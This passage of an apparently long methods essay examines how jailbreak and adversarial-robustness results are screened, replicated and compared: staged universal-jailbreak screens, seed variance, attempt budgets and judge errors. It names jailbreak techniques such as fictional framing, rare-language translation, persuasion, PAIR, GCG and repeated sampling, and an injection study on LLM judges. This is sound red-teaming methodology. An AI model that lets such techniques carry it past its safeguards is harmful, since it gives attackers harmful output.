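Selection inflates results in the same way whether the candidates are drugs or defences, so these findings should hold in direction for adversarial machine learning, though not in size, because the simulation took its numbers from one group of studies on blood pressure. Repeating an experiment is also usually much cheaper with software than with animals. Attackers adapt to defences that work, which has no equivalent in blood-pressure research, so a defence can pass both stages and still fail against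 an attack that someone designs the following month.

### Two staged screens in practice

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI searched for "universal" jailbreaks of commercial language models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in an area of risk, such as cyberattacks. Testing all 1,500 candidate variants on four models, with 360 requests across five areas, would have taken more than two million trials, so the team screened them in stages and judged each combination of variant, model and area separately.

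| Stage | Requests per area | Share of successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24, none of them from stage 1 | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

Stage 1 used a ninth of the full number of trials. With a perfect judge, a variant whose true success rate is 30% of requests would pass stage 1 about 19% of the time, but the larger stage 2 only 3% of the time. A variant whose true success rate is 75% would pass stage 1 in 97% of cases. A small first test with a lenient pass mark can therefore remove most weak candidates while losing few strong ones.

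The last stage is less independent than the second because its 72 requests include the 32 on which the variant had already passed the earlier stages. This probably inflated the results only slightly, since the earlier pass marks were well below the final one. A confirmatory evaluation would report the 40 new requests separately.

The screen may have missed more real successes because of the judge's errors than because of the staging. Compared with human labels, FAR.AI's automated judge counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates were the same for every variant, a variant would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% pass mark. Hundreds of variants reached it, so the judge presumably misses fewer of the clear successes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted. One could measure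 the loss by running a random sample of the rejected variants on the full set.

The FAR.AI results also show that the base rate depends heavily on where candidates come from. Of the 1,500 variants, 1,000 were random combinations of known techniques and 500 came from one experienced tester. For the model Grok 4.5, 63 of the random variants (6%) were universal jailbreaks, against 385 of the expert's (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Both pools faced the same gate, so a positive result from the expert's pool was far more likely to be true before anyone ran the second stage. Neither pool produced a universal jailbreak for the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

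In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) examined whether a gate helps at all, using network intrusion detectors, which are classifiers that distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic. Operators retrain these detectors as traffic changes and must decide whether each new model should replace the old one. Because the study concerns replacing deployed models, it provides no direct evidence about publishing claims.

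Its gate compared the new model with the old one on 32 labelled examples of recent traffic. The lenient version accepted the new model if it did at least as well, and the strict version only if it did better. The researchers tried both versions on three standard datasets, with 30 runs of each test, and compared them with deploying every new model.

The researchers first trained the new models on only 512 examples per class, compared with 2,000 for the old model. When the traffic had not changed, deploying every new model reduced accuracy. Both gates recovered some of that loss on all three datasets, and the strict gate gained 1.7, 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers trained the new models on 2,000 examples per class as well, the gates brought no significant gain in any of these six comparisons (two gates on three datasets), nor in six more with changing traffic. In one of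 these, the strict gate reduced accuracy by 0.34 points.

This is roughly what the base-rate formula implies. With equal data and unchanged traffic, a new model is almost a copy of the old one, so a gate has hardly any bad candidates to stop. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues stress that they measured average benefit, and that a gate might still catch a rare disastrous model.

The experimenters caused some of the harm that the gate prevented. In an earlier set-up, each new model had to use data preparation fitted to the old model. On one dataset, deploying every new model in that set-up lowered performance by about 5 points, and the lenient gate recovered more than that. Once each new model had its own data preparation, deploying them all gained 1 point, and the gate added only 0.6. The first step with an unfair comparison is therefore to make it fair. The same applies to papers that introduce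 a method, where comparisons are often unfair in the method's favour.

A gate can substitute for a fair comparison when the comparison would require too many labels. On one dataset with unchanged traffic, new models handicapped with less data lost 1.70 points. The strict gate reduced this loss to 0.03 points, using 32 labels per decision. Giving the new models equal data did slightly better but took 2,976 more labels each time.

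### What should happen to a result that fails?

A failed check can mean that an idea does not work or only that the experiment was too small to tell, and these call for different responses. *Improving preclinical studies through replications* describes three options after a preclinical study: stopping because the effect is absent or too small to matter, gathering more evidence, or moving on to a clinical trial. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues built a similar rule for their detectors. It accepts a new model if the whole range of plausible values for the model's advantage is above zero, rejects it if the whole range is below zero, and otherwise waits for more data, up to a fixed limit.

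The same rule works for attacks and defences, but the next step depends on which check failed. If an adaptive attack defeats a defence within its threat model, the claim about that version has failed, though the idea may return to exploration in another form. If the judge is unreliable, the question remains open and the researcher needs to measure again. If a gain appears with only some seeds, the researcher needs more runs. If a large test shows that the gain is too small to matter, that is a reason to stop.

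Sending work back to exploration also carries a risk, because a null idea tested often enough will eventually pass. If the screen passes null ideas 20% of the time, the chance that one passes at least once in three independent attempts is 49%. For five independent attempts at the 5% confirmatory test, the chance is 23%. A researcher who returns to exploration should therefore record the failure and use new data for the next test. She can also fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted error among them, for example by testing five times at the 1% level instead of once at 5%. In the intrusion-detection study, a detector similarly has one error budget for its whole period of use.

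### Money and delay

Strict criteria may favour groups that can afford them, and the clearest evidence for this comes from preclinical biology. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (Rotter, Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes the experience of 17 publicly funded German projects, each set up to confirm earlier findings in at least two laboratories. Projects struggled with staff turnover, hidden costs and unrealistic schedules. Only one of the twelve projects in the first round had a designated study coordinator, and in nine the lead scientist also coordinated the study. Rotter and colleagues conclude that such studies are practically infeasible without coordinated support from funders and institutions, and add that some journal editors dismiss confirmatory work as lacking novelty.

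Not all of this applies to software. Testing a jailbreak doesn't require shipping compounds between laboratories or getting permits for animal experiments, which caused one of the worst delays. But computing time, access to commercial models and skilled human attackers are all expensive, and FAR.AI's first stage alone comes to 240,000 trials. The burden is also heaviest for the systems that best resist attack. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across those it tested.

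The objection is strongest if reviewers require a confirmatory test for publication. It is weaker if small groups can publish exploratory results labelled as such and leave the confirmation to others. A group can also narrow its claim to what it has the resources to test, such as one model instead of all models. Some of the best habits, such as recording every variant tried, take little effort. Better statistics can also help. *Increasing efficiency of preclinical research by group sequential designs* proposes that researchers analyse the data at planned points, with thresholds that allow for the repeated looks, so that they can stop early when the answer is clear. Lax criteria also harm small groups, since they are least able to spend a year extending a defence that never worked.

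Despite the other objection, entry criteria shouldn't delay warnings about live vulnerabilities, since a researcher can report a verified break without running more seeds or baselines. Someone who has made a deployed system fail can tell its owner the same day and work out later how general the attack is. FAR.AI followed a similar order on a larger scale when it gave the companies an unredacted report before publishing a version without the operational details.

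A private warning can be worth sending even before the vulnerability is verified. In the example of 100 ideas, the screen alone left 18 false results and 8 true ones. Reporting all 26 is worthwhile if missing a real vulnerability does more than 2.25 times as much harm as investigating a false alarm, which is almost certainly the case for a widely used system. For claims that a defence works, a false claim does more harm than a delay of a few months, because the delay leaves users with the protection they already have, while the false claim may lead them to give it up.

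## How many random seeds does a stable result need?

The number of seeds needed depends on how much a result varies from run to run, compared with the smallest gain that matters. If robust accuracy varies by 0.3 points and the smallest gain that matters is 0.5 points, about six runs of each method are enough. For one published set of measurements, the same calculation gives about 135 runs of each method.

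### Where the variation comes from

Four things can change when a researcher repeats an experiment. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so the same recipe produces different models. An attack that searches for a harmful change or a persuasive phrasing starts at a random point, and from some points it may get stuck. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The test items are also a sample, and a different 100 images or requests would have given a different score.

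A seed may control the first three of these together, or only one of them. If a company runs the target model on its own servers, the researcher's seed may not control text generation. A paper that reports "five seeds" should therefore state which random choices changed between runs. Five attack runs against one trained model do not show how another trained model would fare.

Suppose a researcher makes *R* independent runs and scores each on the same *N* items. The variance of the average score is then roughly

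$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{RN}$$

Here σ_run is the standard deviation between runs, σ_item captures differences in difficulty between items, and σ_rest covers everything else, such as randomness in text generation. Testing more items shrinks the last two terms but not the first. An interval computed over the items of a single run omits the first term, even when that term is large.

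*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an extreme example of pseudoreplication, in which someone simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and treats them as a million independent observations. The resulting interval can be more than ten times too narrow. The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number and calculate with those numbers.

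### Resampling both runs and items

If every run uses the same items, one score per run captures the variation between runs but not the variation due to the choice of items. Gros and Gleave (2026) accounted for both in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They tested whether language models acting as judges are harder to fool when the text they assess is formatted as a tool's output, which models are supposed to trust least. They compared five prompt layouts on seven models and three tasks.

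Each combination had 18 attack searches, with six seeds for each of three attacker models. Each search had seven rounds to find a string that fooled the judge on 20 items, and its best string was then tested on 60 new items.

Results varied widely between searches. When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers and the whole prompt was a single message, the strings fooled it on 28% of items on average, with a standard deviation of 36 points between searches. Treating the results from 18 searches on 60 items each as 1,080 independent trials would give a standard error (the typical chance error of the average) of 1.4 points. Calculating it from the spread between searches gives about 8.5 points.

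To get an interval for the difference between two layouts, Gros and Gleave simulated repetitions of their study:

1. For each attacker model, draw six searches at random from its six, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others drop out.
2. Draw 60 items from the 60 in the same way, and use the same draw for both layouts, so that most of the luck in the choice of items cancels out.
3. Recompute both success rates and the difference between them.
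4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

For GPT-5.4 on the maths task, the tool format raised the attack success rate by 31.6 points over the single-message layout, with an interval from 13.1 to 49.9. The researchers had expected the opposite effect, and the interval excludes zero even though the searches were noisy. Compared with a layout that put the instructions in a separate system message, the tool format raised the rate by 17.1 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 37.6. This interval includes zero, so eighteen searches per layout were too few to establish a difference of that size.

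These intervals describe new searches by the same three attacker models. A fourth attacker might behave differently, and resampling cannot capture that variation because the experiment did not include it. The average measures how easily such a search finds an attack, not the worst case. Gros and Gleave avoided reporting only the best search because one lucky run could decide the comparison.

### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

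Some of the largest variation between training runs appears in certified robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image classifiers on each of two datasets, changing only the seed. The datasets were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and a set of images of the surface of Mars, classified by whether they showed frost. Training stopped once a network reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images.

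For each of 100 test inputs, a verifier (a program that searches for proofs) then had five minutes to prove that no change of up to ε per pixel would alter the network's answer. The MNIST networks' accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified robustness at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

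Le and Cao compared this with the largest gain in each of eleven papers from 2019 to 2026 on improving certified robustness. These gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval. Because every gain was smaller than both 28.9 and 11.8, Le and Cao concluded that results in this field are likely unconvincing.

The measurements are important, but they do not support such a broad conclusion. The ten networks were trained in the ordinary way, whereas the eleven papers propose methods for making networks provably robust, using other models and mostly other data. How much the networks in those papers vary is unknown. The stopping rule also made the ten networks' accuracies similar, which partly explains the contrast between 0.057 and 28.9.

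The figure of 28.9 also comes from the perturbation size at which the variation was greatest. Networks can differ little when ε is very small, because each is certified on nearly every input, or when ε is large, because each is certified on almost none. The MNIST average fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each step of 0.001. If the networks' curves have similar shapes, a standard deviation of 28.9 points means they differ by only about 0.001 in the perturbation they can withstand, roughly a seventh of 0.007.

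For the Mars images, the standard deviation of 11.8 points was the highest of six, and the other five lay between 4.9 and 6.3. Five of the eleven published gains are larger than 6.3 points. Le and Cao tested whether the true standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain, and got *p* = 0.046. But they chose the highest of the six standard deviations for this test, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

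A sample of 100 inputs is small enough to add noise of its own. Le and Cao checked this by splitting the inputs into halves and correlating the networks' scores on the two. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so the networks really did differ, and more inputs would not have brought them together. For Mars it fell as low as 0.311. By the usual formula for combining two half-tests, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), only about 47% of the variance between the networks' full scores was then stable. The rest came from using a short test, and more inputs would have reduced it. (With ten networks, these correlations are themselves rough.)

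A gain smaller than the standard deviation can still be real, because the standard deviation describes single runs, and averaging over many runs can reveal a much smaller difference. Le and Cao do establish, however, that researchers shouldn't assume the variation is negligible, and that readers can't check this in a paper without repeated runs.

### Studies in which seeds hardly matter

Results from adversarial training look very different. *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports five runs of a classifier trained on photographs in which some classes were rare. Robust accuracy ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies attacks that change only a few pixels. It reports standard deviations between 0.2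 and 0.7 points for four training methods with three seeds each.

These figures are for robust accuracy under particular attacks, in networks trained to resist attacks. The MNIST figures are for proofs about networks without that training. Either difference could explain the gap, so a researcher should not use a standard deviation from one kind of study in the other.

Even with so little variation, the number of runs needed depends on the size of the claimed difference. Zhong and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 31.0% for an earlier fast method to 63.0%, a gain far larger than seed variation could plausibly produce. But their two choices of labels for generating the training attacks gave 63.0% and 62.6%, and with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a second set of runs could easily reverse that order. Cho and colleagues' results show the same contrast. Their method beat the best competitor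 by 5.5 points on rare classes, but its lead in overall robust accuracy under a stronger set of attacks was 0.15 points.

A few runs can also miss a rare failure. Fast adversarial training can collapse and leave a model with no robustness, as Zhong and colleagues describe. If a method collapsed in one run out of ten, three runs would show no collapse 73% of the time. Cho and colleagues repeated only their own method, so how much the competing methods vary across runs is unknown.

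### Do three or four seeds suffice?

Attack searches can vary even more between seeds than trained models do. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. The study used it to attack GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model acting as an agent with simulated files, e-mail and other tools. Some of the files contained malicious instructions.

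The algorithm needs a rule for when two situations count as the same. The team compared a rule based only on the names of the tools used with one that also considered the details and the user's messages. They ran each for 90 seconds with the same five seeds and counted "findings", meaning episodes that triggered a security alarm.

| Seed | 42 | 123 | 456 | 789 | 1337 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
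| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Full detail | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The detailed rule has the higher mean only because of seed 42. On the other four seeds, the two rules produced seven findings each. The team estimates that 70–90% of findings are false alarms rather than attacks.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the averages stabilized after three or four seeds, but they warn that they tried only one order of seeds and computed no intervals. Their order starts with seed 42, and the running average for the detailed rule is 16, 8, 5.7, 5.3 and 4.6. If seed 42 comes last instead, the running average is 0, 0.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 4.6, so someone who stopped after four seeds would have reported less than half the five-seed average.

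The standard deviation supports the same conclusion. The paper gives it as 6.0, but the five counts yield 6.5. With four seeds, that means a standard error of 3.3 findings and a 95% interval of about 10 findings either side of a mean of 4.6. Estimating the mean to within two findings would take roughly 40 runs. Three or four seeds are enough to show that a single seed is unreliable, but too few to give a stable estimate.

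Most of the paper's other experiments used only seed 42. In one of them, extra rewards for promising behaviour cut findings from 16 to 1, which the team calls a collapse. On the other four seeds, the search without those rewards produced between 0 and 4 findings, so a result of 1 would not have stood out. The team lists the reliance on one seed as a limitation.

### Calculating the number of runs

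Suppose a researcher compares two methods with *n* runs each. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of one method, and δ the smallest gain that matters. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, δ has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

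The table applies this to an invented defence and to several of the cases above.

| Comparison | σ | δ | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented defence, robust accuracy | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 6 |
| Two choices of training labels | 0.7 points | 0.4 points | 48 |
| Two Go-Explore rules (averaged variance) | 4.7 findings | 2.8 findings | 45 |
| Mars networks, highest variation | 11.8 points | 8.5 points | 30 |
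| MNIST networks, highest variation | 28.9 points | 9.85 points | 135 |

General rules of thumb work badly because the number of runs needed depends so heavily on this ratio. Krishnamachari recommends at least 10 seeds and calls 30 comfortable, which is sensible advice when the variation is unknown. But 30 runs would be wasteful for a gain of 32 points with a standard deviation of 0.7, and far too few for the MNIST networks.

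The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, because it treats σ as known. A researcher who estimates σ from the same runs should use Student's *t* distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate and adds about one run per method. For the invented defence, six runs give a power of about 74%, and seven are needed to reach 80%. The formula also assumes roughly bell-shaped results, so it is only a crude guide for the Go-Explore counts.

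A larger problem is that researchers usually estimate σ from a few pilot runs. After five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 2.9 times the estimate, which would multiply the number of runs needed by about eight. After ten runs, it could plausibly be 1.8 times the estimate. Planning with a value somewhat above the pilot estimate is therefore safer.

### Paired seeds and lucky seeds

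A researcher can sometimes save runs by pairing them. She gives both methods the same seed, and with it the same starting weights, order of examples and test items, and then analyses the difference within each pair. If the two results in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is

$$15.7\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of seeds needed. Sharing a seed does not guarantee any correlation, because once one method uses an extra random number, everything after it may differ. In the Go-Explore study, pairing would have reduced the standard deviation of the difference only from 6.7 to 6.3 findings. Testing both methods on the same items is usually a more reliable way to get correlated results. Krishnamachari also advises running both methods on the same machine, in random order, so that a change in conditions does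 not favour one of them.

Choosing the best seed is a form of tuning, as Le and Cao argue against the idea that researchers can simply keep the network with the highest certified robustness. If a researcher reports the best of ten seeds for her own method but tries only one for its competitor, she has tuned only her own method. Her score is also inflated, as it would be if she had picked the best of several variants of any other kind.

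A certificate is a proof about one particular network, so a company that wants to deploy one network may reasonably train ten with different seeds and keep the best. It should choose the network on one set of inputs and report the result on another. The best networks would probably have stayed ahead on the new inputs for MNIST, and less reliably for the Mars images. The result then applies to that network, or to the whole procedure of training ten and keeping one, but it does not show that a typical run of the training method performs as well.

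### When only one run is affordable

If a researcher cannot train a large model twice, she can still narrow the claim to the model she has and repeat the parts of the experiment that need less compute, such as the attack search and the text generation. Preregistering the study does not remove the limitation, because results from one training seed cannot show how the result varies between training runs.

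If she wants to claim more, she needs an estimate of σ from another source, such as smaller versions of the same model or published repetitions of a very similar experiment. With one run per method, the difference between two methods' scores has a standard deviation of σ√2, so it should exceed about 2.8σ before she treats it as more than luck. That threshold is about 2 points if σ is 0.7 points, and about 80 points if σ is 28.9. The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of σ, and variation in a small model may be a poor guide to variation in a large one.

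### A stability criterion

For a gate, which can be more lenient than the confirmatory test, the calculations above suggest this rule:

- Before the runs, the researcher names the smallest gain that matters. The average gain then has to reach at least half of it. (A threshold at the full value would reject half of the methods whose true gain is exactly that large.)
- She makes at least five new pairs of runs, with seeds that played no part in choosing the method. If σ is more than about 0.6 times the smallest gain that matters, she uses the formula to set a higher number.
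- With five pairs, the new method has to win at least four. With a higher number, the 95% interval for the average gain has to lie above zero.

For a defence, each run includes training the model again and attacking it again. For an attack, it includes the whole search.

With σ = 0.3 points, a smallest gain of 0.5 points and no correlation within pairs, about 85% of methods whose true gain is 0.5 points would pass with five pairs, as would about 8% of methods with no gain. Requiring a win in every pair would by itself reject 47% of the same real gains. This requirement is even less reasonable when results are noisier. If a new method truly raised the certified robustness of the MNIST networks by 9.85 points, it would win only about 60% of the pairs.

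## When can two attack success rates be compared?

A researcher can compare two attack success rates if they estimate comparable quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Running more seeds cannot fix a failure of either condition, because an unfair comparison or a faulty judge produces the same error in every run.

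In their example, a new jailbreak has a 65% success rate and a competitor's has 40%. Calling the new one superior is an inference beyond the observed results. It also assumes that jailbreaks should be judged by this success rate rather than, for instance, by their cost.

Statistics can support part of the inference by showing how uncertain the difference is. If each method was tested on 100 requests, the 95% interval for the 25-point difference runs from about 12 to 38 points. With 20 requests, it runs from −5 to 55. But neither interval accounts for the old method having one try at each request while the new one had fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken that to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

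### Matching the number of attempts

If every independent attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the same attack has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in one attempt, about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks. Generation Exploitation, introduced in 2023, varies a model's sampling settings, while GCG uses gradients to search for a suffix to add to the request. The comparison reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But for each request, Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, whereas GCG drew only one.

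Chouldechova's team repeated the experiment on two small Llama 2 models and drew 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under nearly every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

The two rates can change separately because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the others. The attack success rate is 20% for either one response or ten. If the model instead complies with every request 20% of the time, the rate is still 20% for one response but 89% for ten. Higher temperatures moved the Llama models towards the second pattern. Converting a published single-response average into a rate for *K* responses therefore requires the results for each request.

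*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows that changing the number of attempts per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The paper tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests. On Vicuna, wrapping the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while repeatedly rewriting the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. With at most five responses per request for each attack, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%.

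If all requests had been equally difficult, five tries at 32% each would have given the fictional scenario a success rate of about 85%, rather than 66%. The rewriting attack ran one search instead of five separate ones, so its success rate fell both because it produced fewer responses and because it explored fewer starting points.

### Equal attempts at unequal cost

Two attacks with the same number of attempts may use very different amounts of computation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation used by two common jailbreaks at their usual settings. For each request, GCG uses 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) and 500 backward passes to compute gradients, then samples one response. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly revises the prompt, samples up to 60 responses but uses only about 60,000 forward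 passes across both models.

PAIR therefore needs more responses than GCG, but GCG needs more passes. Which count matters depends on the threat model. A company can notice someone who sends sixty similar prompts to its service, while an attacker with a private copy of the model pays only for computing time. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks. If neither is fixed, the comparison is usually meaningful only when one attack is better on every measure.

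Researchers who attack image classifiers have gone further in standardising budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, describes AttackBench, which has compared 102 attacks on nine networks. It limits every attack to the same total number of forward and backward passes. It also scores each attack across a range of limits on how much an image may be changed (ε), because an attack can do well at one ε and badly at another.

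### Asking again without an attack

An attack that gets fifty attempts should be compared with a baseline that also gets fifty. The simplest baseline is to send the unmodified request fifty times, with the same model settings and the same judge. This separates the effect of changing the prompt from the effect of repeating the request.

A baseline of unmodified requests can be much stronger when it gets as many tries as the jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each allowed about 50 tries per request, with unmodified requests that got one try. On Llama 2-7B, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova's team sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, unmodified and at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the first experiment, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used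 different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but the single-try baseline clearly made the jailbreaks look more effective than they were.

Repeated sampling can raise the success rate even without a high temperature. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, no unmodified request to Llama 2-7B succeeded on a single try. When the researchers sent each request 100 times at their software's default temperature, 50% of requests succeeded at least once according to their strictest judge, and about 42% did according to an informal reading by hand. The best of the eight attacks reached only 30% on this model with the same judge, although none of them used more than 25 responses.

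An attack that only equals this baseline may still be useful if it needs fewer responses. Plotting success against the number of responses shows this advantage, which a single rate at *K* = 50 can miss.

### How judge errors reverse a ranking

Once the attempts match, the comparison still depends on the judge. Let *p* now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected observed rate is

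$$\text{TPR}\times p+\text{FPR}\times(1-p)$$

The table applies this to two hypothetical attacks. The judge correctly identifies 90% of real successes for both attacks, but it wrongly counts many more failures as successes for attack B, perhaps because B produces strange text.

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 30% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 30.5% |
| Attack B | 10% | 0.9 | 0.40 | 45% |

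Attack A is three times as effective as attack B, yet B has a much higher measured success rate. If the judge had the same error rates on both attacks, the observed difference would equal the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Equal error rates can therefore shrink the difference but cannot reverse it, provided the judge is better than guessing.

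A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still bias the comparison between their attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, where the true success rate is 50% on both. The observed rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. They also cite a published attack for which two judges ranked two models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

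Such errors can produce a statistically significant difference between models that human labels don't show. Beyer and colleagues examined a comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe (*p* ≈ 0.004), while human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe (*p* ≈ 0.38). Beyer's team also ran two common judges on more than five million responses. The attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and by much less for others.

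**False alarms add up over attempts.** If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, and these errors are independent, an attack that tries each request 50 times and always fails will appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be useless for an attack that relies on many attempts. Sending the unmodified requests the same number of times helps to expose this problem, but not completely, because the judge may make fewer false alarms on those responses than on responses to the attack.

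A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them by solving the equation for *p*:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For attack B this gives (0.45 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 10%, as it should. In practice she has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for every new attack or defence. If the judge wrongly counts 40 of 100 real failures as successes, the true FPR could plausibly lie anywhere from 30% to 50%, and B's corrected success rate from zero to about 25%. For attack A, where the judge makes five such errors in 100, the corrected rate could lie between about 24% and 33%. Correction works well for a judge that was already good, but with a bad judge the researcher needs many more labels or a different judge.

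### Eight attacks and three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers scored all eight attacks with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave each response a risk score. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, checked whether the response refused and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. The table gives the success rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

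| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Prompt revision by a second model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final Vicuna responses selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those 31 contained no refusal but gave the attacker nothing useful, so keyword matching was wrong for this attack.

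The other disagreements are harder to settle. The classifier found no successes for the fictional scenario, where Qwen3-30B found 56 in 150 cases, so neither judge is consistently stricter. They may define success differently or make different mistakes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only with independent human labels, and the study has only its informal readings.

Persuasion's first place with Qwen3-30B as the judge is also somewhat suspect. The same model wrote the persuasive prompts, and it judged all 50 of them successful on Vicuna. It also guided PAIR's search. An attack can overfit to the judge that guides it, which is a good reason to use a different judge for the final score.

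The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It covers only three small models and 50 requests, and nobody repeated the complete experiment, so it claims no statistical significance. The attacks had different budgets in the main comparison. The judges also sometimes scored different responses, because each procedure had its own way of choosing among several. The results therefore don't show which jailbreak is best, but they do show that a ranking can depend on choices that many papers barely describe.

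### Requests and implementation

Even a perfect judge cannot make a test valid if its requests are unsuitable. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests in their "political activities" category. Chouldechova's team read the ten requests in that category and found that only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers a harmless question has not failed, so the high rate is weak evidence about the models' safety.

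Beyer and colleagues add that most collections are too small. A collection typically contains 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only part of it, sometimes as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same request. With a sample of that size, a five-point lead is hard to distinguish from luck.

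Details of the code can matter as much as the sample. Beyer's team ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 requests and changed one or two details at a time, such as the conversation format, the filter for impossible inputs and the model's numerical precision. A careful researcher might make any of these choices. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the standard instructions at the start of the conversation. In another test, on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible character lowered the rate from 91% to 63%.

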